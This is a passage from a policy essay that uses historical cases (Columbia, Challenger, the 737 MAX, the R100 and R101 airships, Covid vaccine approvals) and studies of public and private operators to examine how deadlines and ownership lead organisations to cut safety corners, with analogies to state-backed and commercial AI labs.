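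NASA's deadline of 19 February 2004 was realistic when the agency chose it, and managers assumed they could postpone it if they had to. A fault grounded the shuttles in the summer of 2002 and other work also fell behind, but NASA kept the date, which left less than 16 months to prepare and launch ten flights. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. In monthly briefings to the head of NASA, more than half the slides usually dealt with how many spare days remained.

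Managers gained time by making people work through holidays, hiring a third shift and reducing testing. They cut corners by NASA's own standards, skipping or deferring some tests that they had earlier called requirements. By December 2002 they still estimated that Node 2 would launch one to two months late, but they kept the official target.

Senior managers told the board that they had felt no undue pressure to meet the date. Many of their staff disagreed, and the board thought the evidence supported the staff. One worker could not understand why "at all costs we were marching to this date". A survey of managers alone would have missed this, and AI executives' descriptions of their own labs' safety culture may also leave out pressure that staff feel.

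Insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank destroyed the space shuttle Columbia. NASA's original specifications did not allow foam to break off and endanger the shuttle, but some came off on most flights. After enough safe landings, NASA began to treat the damage as a repair job between flights rather than a danger to the crew.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam fell from the tank and hit one of the boosters. Managers had classed every earlier loss they knew of from that part of the tank as an anomaly, which meant NASA had to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study and let its due date slip until after two more flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam from that area on the next flight at 1 percent. The board found that foam had come off there on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about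 10 percent. Over the ten flights planned before the Node 2 date, the chance of at least one more loss would be about 10 percent at the safety office's rate and 65 percent at the rate the board found.

Foam hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after the shuttle lifted off on 16 January 2003. In 1988 NASA had asked a crew to inspect similar damage with a camera, but this time managers declined to have the crew look or to request pictures from orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, also had to prepare the next one, and most of her questions about the foam were about whether it would delay that launch. She read the case for flying that managers had accepted the previous October, at a meeting she attended without objecting, and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

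The board concluded that the Node 2 date influenced many decisions before the launch and, more cautiously, that it "may well have subtly influenced" how managers treated the foam. NASA was already calling foam damage an accepted risk in 1992, nine years before it chose the Node 2 date, so the date can't explain how managers had come to regard falling foam as normal. It can help explain why they left the October loss unresolved.

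Budget cuts began earlier and probably mattered as much. The shuttle's budget had shrunk for a decade, leaving fewer people to do the work, and the limit of four station flights a year was also meant to save money. NASA did not need to make a profit, but it still had to do more work with less money and prove to its funders that it could. A public AI lab in the same position would be far less patient than supporters of public funding hope.

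### How a promise becomes a waiver

In each programme, leaders committed to a schedule before engineers knew how long the work would take. That commitment became a number managers could check every week, such as flights a year or days to spare, but they had no equally simple measure of the safety they were giving up. People concentrated on the number, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory of hard-to-measure work predicts.

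Managers facing a fixed deadline need not skip tests if they have money for more staff and equipment. If the budget is also fixed, they can reduce the project's scope or its margin for error. Reducing the scope usually means telling a minister or Congress, whereas an official a few levels down can often reduce the margin by signing a waiver.

Waivers then tend to multiply, because even unsafe flights usually return. If each flight with a waiver had a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster, far more than anyone would knowingly accept, six in a row would still all return safely 78 percent of the time. The six flights under Mulloy's waivers therefore made a seventh look ordinary, even though they gave NASA very little evidence that the seals were safe.

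Objections weaken as they move up an organization because each manager reports the conclusion and leaves out most of the argument. By the time Thiokol's warning reached Marshall's director, it was presented as an issue that experts had discussed and settled, and nobody had to lie for that to happen. A minister who asks whether an AI model is ready will probably get an answer based on several layers of summaries, each written by someone who knows which answer the minister wants.

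The evidence for this sequence is uneven. At Windscale, safety margins were clearly narrowed, but the evidence that warnings were suppressed on their way up the hierarchy is much weaker. Challenger provides the best evidence on dissent, although the political promise behind it was a flight rate rather than a date. The best evidence on a fixed date comes from Columbia, because the investigation board had briefing slides that showed managers cutting tests to save days.

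### Giving someone else the power to say no

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. Shuttle managers had been responsible for cost and schedule and had also decided when to waive technical requirements, so they benefited from the waivers they granted. The new authority would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and be the only body able to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on his own boosters under such a system.

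In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they wanted engineers to redesign another part of the fuel tank's foam first. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. He also argued that a delay would create more schedule pressure later, since the president had ordered NASA to retire the shuttle by 2010. The two officials accepted the decision, and Discovery returned safely in July.

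This was an improvement on 1986, because the objections reached the person in charge, who answered them openly. But the officials had only an advisory vote, and the person who could overrule them was also responsible for the schedule. The Future of Life Institute has complained of the same weakness at OpenAI, a commercial lab whose leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

Independent oversight is harder to arrange when the same government runs a project and oversees it. Windscale's owner investigated the accident there, and no outside regulator had to approve a shuttle launch. South Korea's AI Safety Institute sits under the ministry that runs the national model contest. A state could let a body that reports to parliament or a court block a release, but it would have to accept that this body might embarrass the government just before an election. A private lab can face a regulator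 that has no stake in its success, unless the government sees the company as a national champion.

### Boeing's deadline

Windscale, Challenger and Columbia are famous because they failed, and investigators look hardest at programmes that have killed people or come close. These cases are good evidence of how a state programme can come to cut corners, but not of how often that happens or whether companies do it less. Comparing them with a commercial disaster shows how much of the pattern is specific to governments.

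In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its main short-haul aircraft. Boeing answered the next year with the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. The programme had countdown clocks in a conference room, much like NASA's screensaver. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down the new software. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated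 in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the regulator about this result.

Another official inquiry was less critical. The transportation secretary asked outside experts to examine how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves aircraft. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process published its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) eight months before the House report. The committee found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the approval process and that the process was not fundamentally flawed, according to ATW's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, though it made 29 recommendations. It also defended letting manufacturers' employees do some certification work for the FAA, as FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved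 737 MAX* reports.

The two inquiries conflict less than they seem to, because the special committee studied the regulator's procedure, while the House committee also examined Boeing's motives and what the company had kept from the regulator. A company can follow an approval process and still withhold a fact that would have changed the outcome. A later expert panel, which conducted more than 250 interviews, drew stark conclusions about Boeing's attempts to build a safety culture, according to The Air Current.

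The sequence from promise to waiver can therefore also occur at a commercial company. Boeing's deadline came from airlines and a rival manufacturer, and it made its promises to customers rather than Congress, but warnings still failed to reach the people who could have acted on them. Unlike NASA, Boeing had an outside regulator, although company employees did part of the regulator's work.

The number of accidents is also a poor measure of how often programmes cut corners. All six flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint landed safely, and the public learned about those waivers only because the shuttle was lost on the seventh flight. A programme that never had an accident may have cut just as many corners without being investigated. A fairer comparison would give a state team and a private team the same job, as Britain did with two airships in the 1920s.

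A political deadline doesn't always override safety. In 1961 President Kennedy publicly promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no crew for more than 20 months, but it still reached the Moon in July 1969. Haste may have contributed to the fire, but the Moon programme was able to stop afterwards. It had far more money than the shuttle programme had in 2002, and it still had spare time in its schedule. An AI lab with a national deadline would likewise face less pressure to cut safety corners if its government paid for delays than if the government fixed both the budget and the date.

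Government owners seem to soften the financial consequences of failure, as Kornai's theory predicts. Congress paid for a new shuttle, Endeavour, to replace Challenger. When regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, the crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and its chief executive lost his job. But the prospect of such a loss did not make Boeing tell the regulator that its test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated erroneously in a simulator.

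## State and private teams on the same task: airships and Covid vaccines

In 1924 the British government ordered two large airships to the same specification. It paid a private company to build one, R100, and had the Air Ministry build the other, R101. When two teams do the same job at the same time with the same engineering knowledge, a difference in how they behave is more likely to come from who owns them. But one pair can still mislead, because the two teams always differ in other ways too.

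In 2020, a Russian state institute and several Western companies raced to develop Covid vaccines. This second comparison is looser than the first, because the developers worked in different countries and under different regulators.

### Two airships from one specification

The government wanted airships to carry passengers and mail around the empire. According to *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015), each had to hold 5 million cubic feet of hydrogen, carry up to 100 passengers and reach India with one stop in Egypt. A Vickers subsidiary built R100 for a fixed price, and the government's own Royal Airship Works built R101. Nevil Shute Norway, R100's chief calculator and later known as the novelist Nevil Shute, joked in *The Airship Venture* (1933) that the gods had arranged the contest to settle whether "capitalism or state enterprise" was better.

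At first the state team tested more. Cardington's engineers built a full-size section of the hull, then loaded and tilted it while electrical gauges measured the strain. They also ran the moving parts of R101's new gas valves through 40,000 oscillations, whereas the airworthiness authorities called the tests on R100's valves "rather inconclusive". Norway complained that the experimental section cost taxpayers £40,000, but Davison thinks engineers today would consider it a vital precaution. The extra testing fits the patience argument, since the state team didn't have to keep to a price.

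R100's builders knew early on that they would lose money on the contract. Their shed leaked, and they had no more than a dozen machines apart from hand tools. In March 1927 they found that they had built faulty material into the ship. Barnes Wallis, the chief designer, investigated and wrote a report recommending changes to the inspection department. Two months later Wallis complained privately that the managing director, Dennistoun Burney, had never discussed the report, although Burney was by then trying to hire a new chief inspector. Hart and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of cost-cutting by a contractor on a fixed price. But the company didn't always economise on safety. When the metal began to corrode, Wallis had 30 men spend three months re-varnishing the whole structure.

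The specification called for engines that ran on heavy oil, because petrol vapour catches fire easily, especially in the tropics. R100's team tried two other kinds of engine before settling on ordinary petrol ones, and the ministry gave R100 the cooler route to Canada. R101 kept its diesels, so its power plant weighed more than 17 tons, compared with less than 9 for R100. Norway writes that R101's designer asked for petrol engines a few months before the first flight, but officials refused because they had paid to develop the diesels. R101 therefore kept the safer fuel, but its engineers later had to make up for the extra weight in riskier ways.

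### Making R101 lift more

R101 first flew in October 1929. Its structure weighed 110 tons instead of the planned 90, and it produced 3.4 tons less lift than its designers expected. R100 was also too heavy to carry its full load, but R101 had the harder journey.

R101 could have carried less fuel if it had made more stops on the way to India. Reginald Colmore, who ran the works at Cardington, had spent two years asking for extra mooring masts at places such as Malta and Baghdad. The ministry replied that it couldn't ask the Treasury for more money until the airships had done some flying, according to Papers Past's *Inquiry Ends*. So the engineers had to find more lift. They gained 3 tons by loosening the wiring around the gasbags so that the bags could expand. They also planned to cut the ship in two and insert a new 45-foot section, which would add about 15 tons more.

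The larger gasbags rubbed against bolts on the frame. On 3 July 1930 the ministry's inspector at Cardington, McWade, reported that the bags touched the frame at thousands of points and now had many holes. The engineers had wrapped the bolts in fabric, but McWade thought padding on that scale was very unsatisfactory and refused to recommend extending the permit to fly. Colmore and a senior ministry official overruled him.

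They had some reason to trust the padding. Davison thinks it reduced the leaks to about the same level as R100's. Gratton (2014), in *Flight Testing the Titanic*, estimates that R101 lost 50,000 to 90,000 cubic feet of gas a day before the final alterations and 20,000 to 30,000 afterwards. But removing the bags and fixing the cause would have taken much longer, and Colmore had little time.

The outer cover was also weak. R101's first officer found that a piece taken from the top of the ship tore like paper. A June memorandum suggested there was "no margin of safety for flight in rough atmosphere" and raised the question of whether public expectations justified the risk of a long journey. Davison reports that nobody passed this warning on to the ministry. Workers replaced most of the cover but left some of the original fabric near the nose.

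### The minister's date

Lord Thomson launched the airship programme as Air Minister in 1924 and returned to office in 1929 to find it late. He wanted to fly to India in R101 and be back in London for the Imperial Conference in October 1930. He was also under pressure in Parliament. In 1929 a peer urged him not to let bad weather stop a promised flight for members of Parliament (Hansard, 1929). In August 1930 an MP asked whether the government expected the Commons to vote more money for airships when the flight still hadn't happened (Hansard, 1930). Time reported Thomson's "plaintive" remark that people might ask why Germany's *Graf Zeppelin* could go round the world while Britain's airships sat in their sheds.

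Thomson's words support both his critics and his defenders. After a flight in October 1929, he promised that "no pressure will be brought to bear on the technical staff". That November, when Colmore proposed the alterations, Thomson agreed that flying to India in early 1930 might do harm and postponed the flight until the end of September. In June 1930, he told the House of Lords that nobody would rush the experiment while he was in charge.

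In July Colmore reported that the lengthened ship should be ready by 22 September, an estimate that made no allowance for unforeseen delays. Thomson replied on 14 July, "I must insist on the programme for the Indian flight being adhered to", adding that he had made his plans accordingly. *The Trial Flight* (Daily Telegraph (Napier), 1930) reports that Thomson later told Colmore at an Air Ministry meeting that his own "natural anxiety" to leave should not affect Colmore's judgement, and added, "There is to be no rush on my account".

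Thomson may have meant his reassurances, but they didn't change the date, so anyone who took him at his word would have had to tell him that R101 wasn't ready. Colmore could resist him to some extent. A colleague testified that Colmore had arranged for an aeroplane to bring Thomson home, so that nobody would have to fly R101 back from India in unsafe conditions to keep the minister's appointments.

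### Seventeen hours

Bad weather kept R101 in its shed until 1 October, which used up the little time left in the schedule. Its captain, Carmichael Irwin, wanted a 24-hour trial with long periods at high speed, followed by a full inspection in the shed. The trial lasted just under 17 hours. An oil cooler failed, so the crew never tested all five engines at full power. Nobody carried out the inspection. Gratton writes that the managers first wanted to refuel and leave for India straight away, but that Irwin insisted on a day's delay so the crew could rest.

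The inquiry heard that Cardington's own experts had suggested shortening the trial because they knew Thomson, the minister, was anxious to leave and they wanted more time to prepare the ship at the mast. Hugh Dowding, the senior ministry officer on board, denied that haste had shortened the trial. He said he had told Colmore to run the full-power test on the way to India and that R101 could have turned back if it went badly, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Loss of the R101* (1930). Colmore's widow wrote that her husband had understood this as a suggestion. If the evidence about the experts was correct, nobody had to order them to give up seven hours of testing, because they already knew what the minister wanted.

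Sefton Brancker, the ministry's director of civil aviation, issued the certificate of airworthiness on 2 October, the day the trial ended, although he had advised more testing before the flight to India. So one ministry had built R101, fixed its departure date, employed the inspector who objected to the gasbags and certified the airship as safe.

R101 left Cardington on the evening of 4 October in worsening weather. Shortly after two the next morning it hit the ground near Beauvais in northern France and caught fire. The crash killed 48 of the 54 people on board, including Thomson, Brancker, Colmore, Irwin and the chief designer, Vincent Richmond. Many of those who might have stopped the flight were on board, so they had risked their own lives as well as other people's.

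The inquiry concluded that gas had escaped suddenly from the front of the ship, probably after the cover tore, and that a downward gust had then caught the ship (The Spectator, *The R101 Report*, 1931). If so, the old fabric and the altered gasbags may both have contributed. Lawton's *Control Response and Crash of HMA R101* (2018) instead attributes the second, fatal dive to a broken control cable. If Lawton is right, the link between the schedule and the crash is weaker, but the managers still cut a safety corner by shortening the trial to much less than the captain had called for.

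### Was R100 any safer?

R100 was better tested than R101. The contract required a continuous flight of 48 hours before the ministry would accept R100, and it stayed up for about 54 hours. By the time it left for Canada in July 1930, it had flown for more than 150 hours. R101 had flown for less than 17 hours in its lengthened form.

John Moore-Brabazon, who helped to run the inquiry, thought this difference was important. In private notes he blamed the fact that political pressure had taken priority over technical problems, and pointed out that R101 had never undergone contract trials like those R100 had to pass. Cardington did not have to hand R101 over to a sceptical buyer, whereas R100's builders had to satisfy a customer, and their rivals, the officials at Cardington, had good reason to look for faults.

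But R100 was also lucky. Near Quebec, turbulence tore a hole in one of its fins that Norway thought "big enough to drive a motor bus through". The crew spent two hours patching it about 1,500 feet above the St Lawrence River. On the same voyage, a novice at the controls nearly flew the ship into the Atlantic. An engine failed in Canada, so R100 flew home on five of its six engines. Norway admitted that the crossing was made for purely political reasons and was technically imprudent: "We did it, and got away with it." If R100 had crashed and R101 had reached India, historians might now cite the two airships as proof that private companies take reckless risks.

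The ministry had accepted R100 months before the Canada flight, so the same officials sent both airships overseas. Comparing the two therefore shows a lot about how the teams built and tested their ships but very little about whether a private owner would have postponed a launch. A company that needed ticket sales to survive might have been as impatient as Thomson.

The two ships also differed because the ministry wanted R100 to follow proven methods and R101 to try out new ones. R101 therefore had more parts that could fail and needed more testing. It also had to fly overland through bad weather, on a route that R100's captain said he had never fancied. R101 would probably have had some of its troubles under any owner.

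Norway's account has shaped the popular view that private enterprise won the contest, but parts of the account are wrong. Only one member of R101's design staff had worked on R38, an earlier government airship that broke up in the air, and R38's chief designer died in that accident. Norway implied that the same people designed both airships. Richmond and Wallis, the two designers, exchanged friendly letters about gas valves in 1927, but Norway wrote that they never corresponded. Davison is more careful but has sympathies too, having worked with the son of R101's assistant designer. The best evidence comes from documents such as Thomson's minute and McWade's letter, which officials wrote before the crash, without knowing the outcome.

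### Sputnik V

On 11 August 2020, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first Covid vaccine. The Gamaleya institute, which belongs to Russia's health ministry, developed the vaccine, and the same ministry registered it. The state investment fund that paid for much of the work named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957.

Gamaleya had tested the vaccine on 76 volunteers. None of them received a placebo, so the institute could measure antibodies but not whether the vaccine prevented disease. The group was also too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a vaccine seriously injures one person in 2,000, the chance of seeing even one case is less than 4 percent among 76 people, while a case is almost certain among 16,000. An association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia asked the ministry to wait for a large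 trial, but the ministry approved the vaccine before that trial began on 7 September.

The vaccine turned out to work well. Gamaleya's researchers reported in *The Lancet* in February 2021 that 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people had caught Covid, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo.

| Vaccine | Large trial began | First approval | Volunteers | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | 7 September 2020 | 11 August 2020 (Russia) | 21,977 | 91.6% |
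| Pfizer-BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | 2 December 2020 (Britain) | 43,548 | 95% |
| Moderna | 27 July 2020 | 18 December 2020 (United States) | 30,420 | 94.1% |

The biologist Enrico Bucci and other scientists found inconsistencies in the Russian figures and asked for the underlying data, but Gamaleya did not give it to them. Even if the published result is right, it doesn't show that the approval was prudent, because nobody knew whether the vaccine worked when Russia approved it in August 2020.

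The German company CureVac's first Covid vaccine also looked promising in small trials, but it was only 48 percent effective in a trial of about 40,000 people, and the company withdrew its application for approval. A government that had registered the vaccine after the small trials would have given millions of people weak protection while better vaccines were on the way.

Russia's early approval of the vaccine in August saved little time and mainly let the country claim to be first. Under the registration, general use could not begin until 1 January 2021, although doctors and other high-risk groups could get the vaccine sooner. Moscow began mass vaccination only in December, when Gamaleya already had early results from the large trial.

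### The companies' pledge

On 8 September 2020 nine companies pledged not to seek approval for a Covid vaccine until a large trial had shown it to be safe and effective. They were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. All of them could gain from being early, so the pledge may seem to be evidence that commercial developers are more careful than state ones.

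But governments were pressing the companies to hurry too. President Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, and had hinted the day before the pledge that one might arrive by then. The US government was paying several of the companies to develop vaccines, and had ordered $1.95 billion worth of doses from Pfizer. The pledge also required little extra of the companies, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, already expected a large trial. It helped mainly by making it harder for any one company to accept a shortcut if the White House offered one.

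The FDA then made an approval before the election almost impossible. On 6 October it published a rule asking for safety data on at least half of the volunteers for about two months after their last dose. The White House had held the rule back, and Trump called it a "political hit job". Ten days later Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote that the company couldn't apply before the third week of November. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, six days after the election, and Trump accused the company and the FDA of delaying the news to hurt him.

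The FDA was not fully independent, because the president could dismiss its commissioner. According to *The Washington Post*, the White House chief of staff told the commissioner on 11 December to authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign. The commissioner disputed this account. The agency authorised the vaccine that evening, but by then the large trial had finished and outside advisers had voted in favour, so political pressure could have sped up authorisation by at most a few hours or days.

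The American government also saved time in a safer way, by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A failed trial would have wasted money, but companies could ship doses within days of a successful one.

The strictness of the approval process explains these decisions better than ownership does. In China, officials allowed emergency use of vaccines from both the state-owned Sinopharm and the private company Sinovac in the summer of 2020, before either had finished its large trials. The German government bought about 23 percent of CureVac in June 2020, but the company still had to convince the European Union's drug regulator, and it waited for its trial results.

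### Who takes the blame for a delay

Thomson had made clear that he wanted to leave on time, so an engineer who held R101 back would have had to take the blame for spoiling his plans. Bourla was in an easier position because Pfizer could point to a published rule that applied to all its rivals, and the president's anger fell partly on the FDA. A regulator has less to lose from a late product if it doesn't own it, and a developer finds it easier to wait when it can blame the regulator.

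Waiting can also do harm. By early December 2020 Covid was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, so another week of vaccine trials could mean more deaths, whereas keeping R101 at its mooring mast for another week would not have. A regulator blamed for a harmful vaccine but not for deaths during a delay may approve vaccines too slowly. Russia's early approval is therefore easier to defend than R101's departure, though it would be easier still if Russia had vaccinated people widely that autumn.

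Governments set the deadlines in both pairs. The deadlines did the most damage to testing where the ministry that wanted the result also owned the developer and granted the approval, as with R101 and Sputnik V. That is a reason to worry about a state-backed AI lab whose own ministry decides when its models are ready. The cases favour commercial AI labs less than they might seem to, because Pfizer needed a regulator's permission before it could sell its vaccine. The companies that build the leading American AI models mostly decide for themselves when they have tested enough, so in that respect they are more like the builders of R101 than like Pfizer.

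## Accidents and violations under public and private ownership

Two airships are too few to show what usually happens. Statistical studies can compare many public and private operators doing similar work, or follow an industry for years before and after its owners change. Studies of water utilities, power plants, hospitals, reactors, railways and coal mines have produced different findings about which kind of owner is safer.

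### Missed samples and dirty air

In the United States, the same environmental laws apply to public and private operators. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records to compare how often each breaks them. Its clean-air data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and its drinking-water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

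The estimates of the effect of public ownership control for factors including an operator's size, past violations, and state, and the poverty and unemployment in its county.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital breaks clean-air rules in a year | 9% more likely | about 1 percentage point |
| Plant or hospital has a high-priority violation | 20% more likely | about 1 percentage point |
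| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | 0.02 a year |
| Water utility's monitoring violations | 29% more | 0.18 a year |
| Regulator fines a clean-air violator | 20% less likely | about 5 percentage points |

The clean-air gap is only about one percentage point, because about 11 percent of the plants and hospitals broke a rule in an average year and the 9 percent difference is relative to that rate. The gap is no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro include the other kinds of facility in the federal records. They attribute this to the variety of those facilities, which is reasonable because a city incinerator has little in common with an aluminium smelter.

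The water results are stronger, and the monitoring violations are the most relevant to AI. A utility commits one when it takes too few samples, analyses them badly or reports a problem late. A missed sample is usually the management's fault, whereas a health violation may come from a polluted river that no manager chose. Missing a sample is also close to what a lab does when it cuts a safety corner.

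But the records don't show whether a utility skipped samples to save money or didn't know how to take them properly. Most of the public utilities belong to cities, counties and local districts, and only 73 to the federal government, so they may be a poor guide to a national laboratory. An earlier study of the same water law, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008), concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro argue that several differences in its detailed results broadly match their own findings.

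### Why regulators go easier on public bodies

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both the extra violations and the rarer fines to politics. A private utility can usually recover the cost of a new filter through its prices. A public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise rates, which voters dislike, or find the money elsewhere.

Public managers also face weaker consequences for breaking the rules. A company that violates them can lose customers and shareholders, but a public agency often has no competitors and rarely closes. It may also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over environmental law at its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

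Regulators also have reasons to go easier on public bodies. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and a threat to close a town's only water supplier is not credible. Teodoro and Konisky (2015) note in *Environmental Regulation* that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Officials may sympathise with fellow public servants working with tight budgets, and they may expect a well-connected agency to get a penalty overturned.

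A hypothetical example shows how these incentives combine. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million, and a private firm that skips it faces a 30 percent chance of a $2 million fine and expects to lose $600,000 in business. Skipping the safeguard costs the firm $1.2 million on average, so it buys it. Now suppose a public operator's chance of a fine is a fifth lower, at 24 percent. If it also expects to lose $600,000 in business, skipping the safeguard costs it $1.08 million on average, and it still buys it. If it has no business to lose, that cost falls to $480,000, and it skips the safeguard. Leniency alone doesn't change the decision in this example, but it lowers the expected cost of skipping the safeguard by $120,000, which could matter in a closer case.

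The evidence of leniency is also weaker than the evidence of violations. Only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Public violators of the clean-air law were 1 percent less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement. The study shows what regulators did, and the political explanation is inferred from their actions. Konisky suggested interviewing regulators as a next step, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. He also warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability.

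A government that regulates its own AI lab would be in much the same position as the EPA. A fine would move money from one public account to another, and an order to stop work could end a project that ministers had promised the country. At Windscale, the reactors' owner set up the inquiry into the fire there. A ministry may also be reluctant to punish a private lab it has chosen as its national champion, since doing so would mean admitting that it had chosen badly.

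### Reactors that had to earn their keep

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American electricity reforms led utilities to sell about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to make more money.

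Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this fear by comparing how safety changed at reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. Suppose that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be the difference between the two declines (0.5 and 0.3), or 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. This method removes improvements shared by the whole industry, but it assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

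Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation, even as the reactors produced more electricity. But Hausman notes that the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*, and the improvement remains in doubt. But Lei and Tsai's result gives no sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

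Most of the sellers were private companies too, although the result is often taken as evidence about public and private ownership. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) describes the sellers as investor-owned regulated utilities. The sales changed how much the owner's income depended on keeping the reactor running, so the study is a fair test of one step in the patience argument. The regulated utilities had some protection from the market, and there is no evidence that it made them safer.

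Hausman's explanation is that preventing small faults is profitable. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever a fault shuts it down. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each day it is shut costs the owner $720,000.

An AI lab often has the opposite incentive, because safety testing delays its revenue. The reactor result applies best to faults that would force the lab to withdraw its product. The result also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that it might not hold under weaker rules, or at a plant about to close, whose owner has few future profits to protect. A lab that expects to run out of money, or to lose its place in a national contest, could have just as little reason to invest in fixing faults.

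The study provides little evidence about catastrophes because it relies on the assumption that a reactor with fewer small incidents is also less likely to have a large one. That is plausible if careful maintenance prevents both, but an owner could become very good at avoiding shutdowns and still neglect an emergency system it has never had to use.

### Britain's railways after British Rail

Britain's railways are a cleaner example of a change of ownership. From April 1994 the government divided British Rail, the state operator, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Critics expected the new companies to save money on safety and worried that so many separate organisations would fail to pass on warnings.

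In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans examined accidents from 1967 to 2003. He extended British Rail's downward accident trends past 1994 and compared the private railway's record with them. A simple before-and-after comparison would have favoured the private companies, because British Rail had been getting safer for decades. Evans gives the results in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010).

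| Accidents in the nine or ten years after privatisation | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person hit by a train | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 |

Every kind of accident was less common than the trend predicted, although only the first and last differences are statistically significant. Train collisions and derailments killed 59 people, when the trend predicted about 40. The excess comes from one collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, which killed 31 people. It is small enough to be due to chance.

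The writer Christian Wolmar used detailed accounts of the Ladbroke Grove crash and the 2000 Hatfield derailment to argue that neither would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible. But British Rail might have had other accidents instead, and accounts of crashes that happened can't show which ones privatisation prevented.

The main weakness is the trend, because nobody knows whether British Rail could have kept improving at the same rate. Evans doesn't claim that privatisation caused the better results. The state also monitored the railway much more closely once it no longer ran it. The Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff in the 1980s and worked mostly by persuasion. It had about 70 by the time of privatisation and 200 by 2006. The study therefore compares a public railway that largely regulated itself with a private one under a growing regulator, and can't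 separate the effect of ownership from that of inspection.

Private ownership of the tracks also lasted only part of the period. Railtrack, the company that managed them, became privately owned in May 1996 and went into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001.

Evans found much the same pattern in Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987. Train accidents had been falling by about 5 percent a year before privatisation, and afterwards they were slightly but not significantly below that trend. In the United States, where railways were private throughout, safety got worse in the 1960s because companies in financial trouble stopped investing in their track. It improved after later reforms restored their profits and strengthened the safety regulator.

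There is little other evidence. The OECD report describes a review by Egan and colleagues (2007), who looked for studies of how privatisation in any industry affected health and safety in rich countries after 1945. Of 13,532 possibly relevant studies, 11 met their standards, and they said that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void". None of the 11 gave robust evidence that privatisation raised injury rates, though one good study found more stress-related illness among staff after a privatisation that cut jobs.

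### State mines and village mines in China

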